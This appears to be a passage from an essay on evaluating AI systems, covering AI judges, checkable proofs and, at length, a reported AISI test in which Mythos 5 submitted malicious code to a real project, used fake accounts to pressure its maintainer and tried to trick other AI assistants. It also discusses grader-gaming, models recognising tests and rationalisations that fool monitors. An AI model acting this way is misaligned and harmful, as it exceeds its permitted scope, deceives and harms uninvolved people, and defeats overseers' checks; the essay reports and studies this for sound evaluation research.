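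These figures show how much information the steps contain. They also come from tasks with explicit requirements that the human judges could understand. Where people cannot follow a strategy, an AI judge that agrees with them may only be repeating their mistake. Yu also lists known biases of AI judges towards long answers and answers phrased like their own. In one experiment, GPT-4 gave high rankings to a meaningless response written in a persuasive style. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly but bad at working out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's opinion, but training against AI graders could well have that effect.

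Human readers can also misinterpret an accurate log. In the records of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's staff first saw, correctly, that the model hesitated and made little progress, which in a person would suggest limited intelligence. The cause was in the harness, so it did not appear in the record of play. The staff found it because they knew what else the model had achieved and were puzzled by the contrast. If they had already thought the model weak, they might have stopped at their first impression.

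Other logs are hard even to read. GPT-6 Astra wrote its notes in its own shorthand, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". Someone who did not know the game could mistake this for gibberish. ARC Prize compared the notes with the games and found that they recorded mechanisms, positions and planned moves in order. It concluded that the model builds a compact symbolic picture of each game.

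People can also read too much into such notes. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the finding extraordinarily vindicating, though he adds that nobody knows how robust the ability is. Anyone who finds what they have long expected in an unfamiliar notation should look for other evidence. Here, the scores provide some, since with the adapter the model needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. It must have learned the rules of these games, whether or not the notes show how. Marcus also says that not knowing how the system works makes him less sure of both what it can and can't do.

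Evaluators may have to choose between a log they can read and a setup in which the system performs best. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra could retain information only by writing it in visible notes. It scored much higher with an adapter that preserved reasoning ARC Prize could not see. The higher score is a better guide to the model's capability, but evaluators have less information about how the model achieved it.

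### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, an evaluator can sometimes confirm a result without following how anyone found it. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn a point into another point by means of polynomials. For example, one map sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). The Jacobian determinant, calculated from the map's derivatives, measures how much it stretches or shrinks a small region around each point. For this map it is

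1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1

so the map stretches nothing anywhere. It is also easy to undo, by sending (x, y) to (x − y², y). The conjecture said that whenever the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, some polynomial map undoes the original.

By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify and very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. To verify it, one calculates the map's Jacobian determinant, confirms that it is a nonzero constant, and checks that the map sends two different points to the same place. Such a map has no inverse, because the inverse would have to send one point back to two.

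Trying every possible map would be hopeless. Three polynomials in three variables, with terms up to the fifth degree, have 168 coefficients between them. Even if each coefficient can only be −1, 0 or 1, there are about 10^80 possible maps. So luck is a poor explanation for the find, and whoever or whatever searched must have had a way to narrow the search. An evaluator can conclude this without knowing what it was, but can't tell from one success how often such searches fail, or how much the people who used the model contributed to this one.

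Most theorems have no such short test, so readers normally have to follow the whole proof. Mathematicians can avoid this by writing the proof in a language such as Lean, in which a small program checks that every step follows from fixed rules. If the proof passes, it is correct, even if nobody yet understands why it works. The check turns process evidence into something close to outcome evidence. People still have to read the theorem's statement and definitions to make sure the program checked the intended theorem, but these are usually much shorter than the proof.

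On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to the Xena Project's November account, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, about 45 percent came with proof code that a computer can check. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error. Good mathematicians make sign errors too, and readers can easily miss one in a long argument, but the Lean proof checker will not accept a step that depends on one. Until somebody has checked a written proof, it is evidence only that the model can write something that looks like a proof.

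AI judges can help check proofs that have no such code, but they are least reliable on the hard proofs for which people most need help. Shabadi, Naik and colleagues found in *Learning Strategies To Break Judges* (2026) that leading AI judges were more likely to miss planted errors in research-level proofs than in Olympiad solutions. Suppose that one proof in five contains a serious error and that a judge never objects to a correct proof. If the judge catches 90 percent of the errors in easy proofs, an easy proof that passes has about a 2 percent chance of being wrong. If it catches only 60 percent in hard proofs, that chance rises to about 9 percent for a hard proof. Requiring three judges to pass the hard proof would reduce the chance to under 2 percent if they miss errors independently, but would not reduce it at all if they miss the same errors.

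### Auditing failures, varying the setup and checking independently

Evaluators who check only an agent's successes, or only its failures, will bias the result. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks, but 6 of the passes came from shortcuts and 8 of the failures were good solutions that the marking program rejected. An evaluator who audits only the passes will correct the score to 54, and one who audits only the failures will correct it to 68. Correcting both kinds of error gives 62. A random sample is usually enough for a rough estimate, but a small one leaves a lot of room for error. An evaluator who finds no marking errors in 20 random failures can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 14 percent of all the failures were mismarked.

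Evaluators can easily find some faults before testing any model. If an agent that does nothing passes, the marking scheme needs repair. Checking for this would have exposed the problem in tau-bench. Evaluators can also confirm that a known correct solution passes. If the designers cannot produce one, the task may be impossible, and this check would have exposed the unsolvable river crossings.

The right test conditions depend on the claim. To compare two models, an evaluator can give them the same simple setup and say so. Before claiming that a model cannot do something, the evaluator should try larger budgets, better memory, suitable tools and different wording. If the score keeps rising as the setup improves, the evaluator hasn't yet found the model's limit. If it stops rising, the claim is stronger but still not certain, because someone else may find a better setup, and a model that holds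 back can look weaker than it is. Publishing the setup, budget and cost with the score lets others judge which claim it supports.

An independent check should not be prone to the same errors as the first. A proof checker, a program that runs the code or an expert who has not seen the first verdict will usually be more useful than a second judge built on the same model as the first. When evaluators can test the result directly, they should do so before debating whether the steps looked sensible.

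## Reading intent from the conduct of AI agents

Evaluators need to know an agent's intent to predict what it will do next, but they have no way to check intent as they can check a proof, which is correct whatever the system that wrote it was trying to do. Suppose a builder knocks down a neighbour's wall. He may have thought the wall was his client's, or misunderstood an instruction to clear the garden. He may have known he had no right to touch it but wanted to finish the job, or he may have done it because he dislikes the neighbour. The rubble looks the same in each case, and watching him knock down more walls may not help, because behaviour does not separate aim from skill.

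When an AI agent attacks an outsider while carrying out a task, knowing what would have stopped it would help us judge its intent, just as it would with a person.

| Explanation | What would have stopped the builder | What should stop the AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Learning whose wall it was | Information that the outsider is a real person |
| Misunderstood instruction | Hearing what the client meant | A statement that the outsider is not a permitted target |
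| Over-persistence | A firm order, or an easier way to finish | A direct ban, or a permitted route to the goal |
| Harmful aim | Supervision, or a lack of tools | Supervision, or a lack of means |

### What Mythos 5 did

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave several models a hacking exercise: to retrieve a protected piece of data, the "flag", from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and that the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. In nine of 43 runs, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

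AISI's full investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on the worst run, in which the model submitted a malicious change to a real open-source software project. The model then created several fake accounts to press the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the exercise, to accept the change. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants into helping. The change never went into the project, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

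Bot Mutiny's news report *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling this conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The description is fair, but the deception does not show what the agent was trying to achieve. People also give false names for different reasons, as a mystery shopper does to assess a store's service.

### Rival explanations

During the run, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if the designers of the exercise had invented them. If it had good reason to think so, the attack rested on a factual mistake. In August, AISI did not know whether this explained the attack. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes AISI's researchers as unsure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action".

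Such an error can be entirely the testers' fault. Anthropic has reported four other incidents in which testers told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet, and Claude attacked real systems. The general instructions in AISI's test contained no such statement, so the model had to reach that conclusion itself.

AISI's set-up may still have encouraged the attack. Cyber Daily reports that a configuration mistake left the task with no apparent solution, which AISI said pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. The instructions told the model not to give up if its first approach failed, and AISI had not thought it necessary to forbid deceiving people. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) placed the responsibility with the testers, writing that AISI "accidentally attacked other companies" while running models with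 their safety filters off.

These facts explain why Mythos 5 had the opportunity and a reason to look for unusual routes, but not why it chose this one. An evaluator who relies on them alone cannot tell whether the model would do the same in ordinary use. To find out, AISI reran the episode with different information.

### Telling the model that its target is real

When an AI agent's record grows too long, software replaces it with a summary, and the agent continues from that. Järviniemi and colleagues took the record up to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious change and had it summarised in the usual way. They then edited the summary and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. Another AI system simulated the response to each action, so nothing reached the real internet.

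The original summary had called the maintainer a "persona", which made the model's earlier guess read like an established fact. The researchers replaced such words with neutral ones in every replay. They then made as many as 16 further edits. In some, they said or implied that the maintainer was a real person and that the model was on the live internet. In others, they said that the maintainer was not a permitted target, that the attack would affect real people, and that it would not help the model reach the flag.

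The researchers also questioned the model directly in the same situation. After about four edits, it said more often than not that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the exercise. But it kept attacking when it resumed the task. With all 16 edits in place, it prepared or carried out an attack in all 25 replays. The researchers then added instructions not to attack and to undo what it had already done, but it still continued in three of 25 replays.

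The edits should have stopped the attack if it had depended on the model's statement that the maintainer was simulated, as should the edit about scope if the model had misunderstood who was a permitted target. The explicit ban stopped the attack in 22 of 25 replays, so the model could act on information in the summary. Of the four explanations, over-persistence fits this pattern best. Järviniemi and colleagues call it a form of "motivated reasoning", in which the model's conclusions depend partly on whether they would let it finish the task acceptably. They think the motive is probably to complete assigned tasks, but say that this is hard to establish.

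The reasons Mythos 5 gave when asked whether the maintainer was real support this reading. The researchers listed 15 kinds of argument they considered clearly invalid. The most common, in 90 percent of the answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which the model took as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent planted by the designers. Many human programmers keep such files. Another was that no proper exercise would make people attack an uninvolved stranger, which assumes that the attack was part of the exercise. In a few answers, the model took independent sources agreeing about dates as a sign of a very good simulation, much as Team B took the failure to find a Soviet submarine detector as a sign that one might exist.

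All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used more of them than less capable Anthropic models did, so a general inability to reason does not explain them well. This evidence is weaker than the replays because the researchers knew the maintainer was real, and people notice bad arguments for a false conclusion more readily than bad arguments for a true one. Some of the arguments may also be honest mistakes. In 12 percent of its answers, the model treated dates in 2026 as a sign of an artificial environment, an easy error for a system trained mostly on data from earlier years.

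In the replays with all 16 edits, Mythos 5 also said more often as the attack went on that the maintainer was simulated and that attacking would help. The researchers asked another model, Claude Opus 5, whether anything Mythos 5 had seen in the meantime justified this. In 18 of the 25 runs, Opus 5 judged that the new observations were evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise. It judged that they were evidence for a link in one run.

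### Why a replay is stronger evidence than a transcript

In the original transcript, Mythos 5 attacked after stating that the maintainer was simulated. The statement may have led to the attack, or the push to finish the task may have produced both the attack and a statement excusing it. The transcript would read the same either way, so reading it more closely does not help determine which happened. An AI monitor has the same problem. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic found that its monitor would probably not have flagged one of the other incidents, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

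A replay with changed information distinguishes the two accounts because they predict different results. Suppose an evaluator thinks them equally likely. Telling the model the truth should stop the attack in perhaps 80 percent of replays if a mistaken belief caused it, but in perhaps 10 percent if the push to finish did. A single replay in which the attack continues then lowers the probability of the mistaken-belief account from 50 percent to 18 percent (0.2 divided by (0.2 + 0.9)). The original statement would not have changed this probability, because it is equally likely under both accounts.

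Harding and Sharadin's test for capability works the same way, by changing the question to see whether the answer changes accordingly. Researchers who study governments cannot do this, because they cannot rerun the summer of 1962 with a Khrushchev who knew how strongly the Americans would react, or Iraq's obstruction of inspectors without Saddam's fear of Iran.

Järviniemi and colleagues also used the replay to compare agents, giving the same edited summaries to other models. Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack, but five others, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, frequently attacked in situations where they said that doing so would harm a real person. AISI's summary therefore didn't make an attack inevitable, and Mythos 5 was not the only model with this fault.

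### What the replays leave open

The experiment changed the wording of the summary but may not have changed what the model accepted. The edited summary listed the maintainer as off limits, but further down it still contained the next steps for continuing the attack against the maintainer. In at least one replay, the model reasoned about this contradiction. A person who found such notes in their own handwriting might also be unsure which part to trust. Mythos 5 might have followed the restriction more reliably if it had come from the user or the developer, as instructions about scope normally do.

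Asking the model directly shows that it could draw the right conclusion from the summary, but asking about harm also draws its attention to harm, which Mythos 5 often did not reason about at all during the task. The gap between what models say and what they do also depends on the question. The researchers found a clear gap in six models when they asked about harm, but in three when they asked only whether the maintainer was real.

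The replays began when the attack was already under way, so they test whether the model would stop and provide less evidence about why it started. The responses to the model's actions were also simulated. A model that pointed this out would have been right, which makes it hard to condemn the statement. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 9 percent of the replays, so such suspicions probably had little effect on its results. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the main comparison because it raised the possibility so often.

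The replays also don't rule out a harmful aim. An agent that wanted to do damage might obey a direct ban to avoid attracting attention. A more telling experiment would be to give the model an easy, permitted way to get the flag and see whether it attacked the maintainer anyway. An over-persistent agent would have no reason to do so. Evaluators often have less evidence than AISI had here. For example, ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for two incidents involving its own agents.

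### Restraint, inability and awareness of the test

AISI also built 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out how common the behaviour is. In each one, the model had already failed several times and could turn to an outsider. Järviniemi and colleagues recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider and, when it did not, the main obstacle cited in its reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not going through with it |
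|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical difficulties |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or not permitted |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical difficulties |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or not permitted |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or not permitted |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or not permitted |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical difficulties |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or not permitted |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same perfect record, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it could not see how to succeed. An evaluator who took its record as evidence of good intent would mistake a lack of skill for restraint, and might be surprised by a more capable successor. The stated reasons come from the models' own reasoning, which may not reflect what determined their behaviour.

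Opus 5.5's record is also hard to interpret, because the newer Anthropic models often raised the possibility that the exercise was testing their conduct, while Mythos 5 did so in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot say whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

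The opposite excuse, that a model misbehaved only because it thought nothing was real, deserves little weight. OpenAI found reasoning of this kind in 0.76 percent of its internal traffic, where the work was real. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

### How much evidence a claim of scheming needs

Researchers say an AI system is "scheming" when it covertly and strategically pursues aims its developers did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI, 2025) compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. It argues that the ape researchers attributed human traits to the animals too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing, and that research on scheming risks the same mistakes.

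The chimpanzee Washoe became famous for signing "water" and then "bird" near a swan. She may have invented a name for it, or she may have signed for the water and then for the bird. One such episode means little unless we know how often she combined signs that made no sense together. The psychologist Herbert Terrace at first thought that his chimpanzee, Nim, was forming sentences. When he studied the videotapes, he found that Nim's teachers had often made the same signs just before Nim did.

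The best argument on this side is that language models learn from human writing, which is full of plots and lies, and that researchers can search a vast number of transcripts. If a model writes something sinister by chance once in 10,000 transcripts, someone who reads 100,000 will find about ten. Like Nim's teachers, researchers can also prompt the conduct they are looking for, as when they tell a model to pursue a goal at any cost. Summerfield and colleagues do not deny that scheming could be dangerous, but they want researchers to state hypotheses in advance and run control conditions that could disprove them.

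Kovařík, Chen and colleagues (2025) address the opposite error. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, they argue that tests stay informative about real use only if their designers consider that an AI system may understand its situation and reason strategically. They recommend game theory for this because it makes evaluators spell out what a system could gain by behaving differently under test.

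Their best argument, another form of Mahran's limit on behavioural tests, is that good conduct proves little if the agent can tell when it is being tested. Suppose an evaluator gives a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerous, meaning that it would attack outsiders in 5 percent of the tests it did not recognise and in none of the tests it did. The model then passes 100 tests without an attack. If it recognised none of them, the chance that it is dangerous falls below 0.1 percent. If it recognised 90, the chance falls only to about 6 percent, and if it recognised all of them, the chance stays at 10 percent.

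Taken too far, this argument can become unfalsifiable, because an evaluator who reads misconduct as proof of a hidden aim and good conduct as proof of concealment will count any behaviour as confirmation. Kovařík and colleagues avoid this as long as they say what a strategic agent would do differently from an honest one, and under what conditions. Testing their claim then requires the same kind of experiment that Summerfield and colleagues ask for, in which the evaluator changes only what the agent has reason to believe about being observed and sees whether its conduct changes. This is difficult in practice because a model that recognises most simulations will also recognise many of those designed to make it think it is unobserved.

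AISI's replays meet much of Summerfield and colleagues' standard because they vary the information, repeat each condition and compare several models. They support the claim that Mythos 5 continued despite information that should have stopped it, but not the stronger claim that it was scheming, which Järviniemi and colleagues do not make.

Either error can have serious consequences. An evaluator who sees a scheme in every odd act may hold back useful systems and choose the wrong remedy, such as looking for a hidden goal when the agent acted as it did because training rewarded finishing tasks by any means. False alarms also make people less likely to believe a true one. An evaluator who dismisses a real scheme as clumsiness may release an agent that harms people and hides it, and the mistake may be irreversible.

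An evaluator can take precautions on much weaker evidence than a public claim about intent would need, because missing a dangerous agent can do more harm than restricting a harmless one. If missing a dangerous agent is 20 times as harmful, restricting an agent is worthwhile once the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5 percent. Some precautions do not depend on intent. AISI, for example, no longer leaves internet access on by default in its cyber tests, which protects outsiders whether an agent is mistaken, stubborn or malicious.
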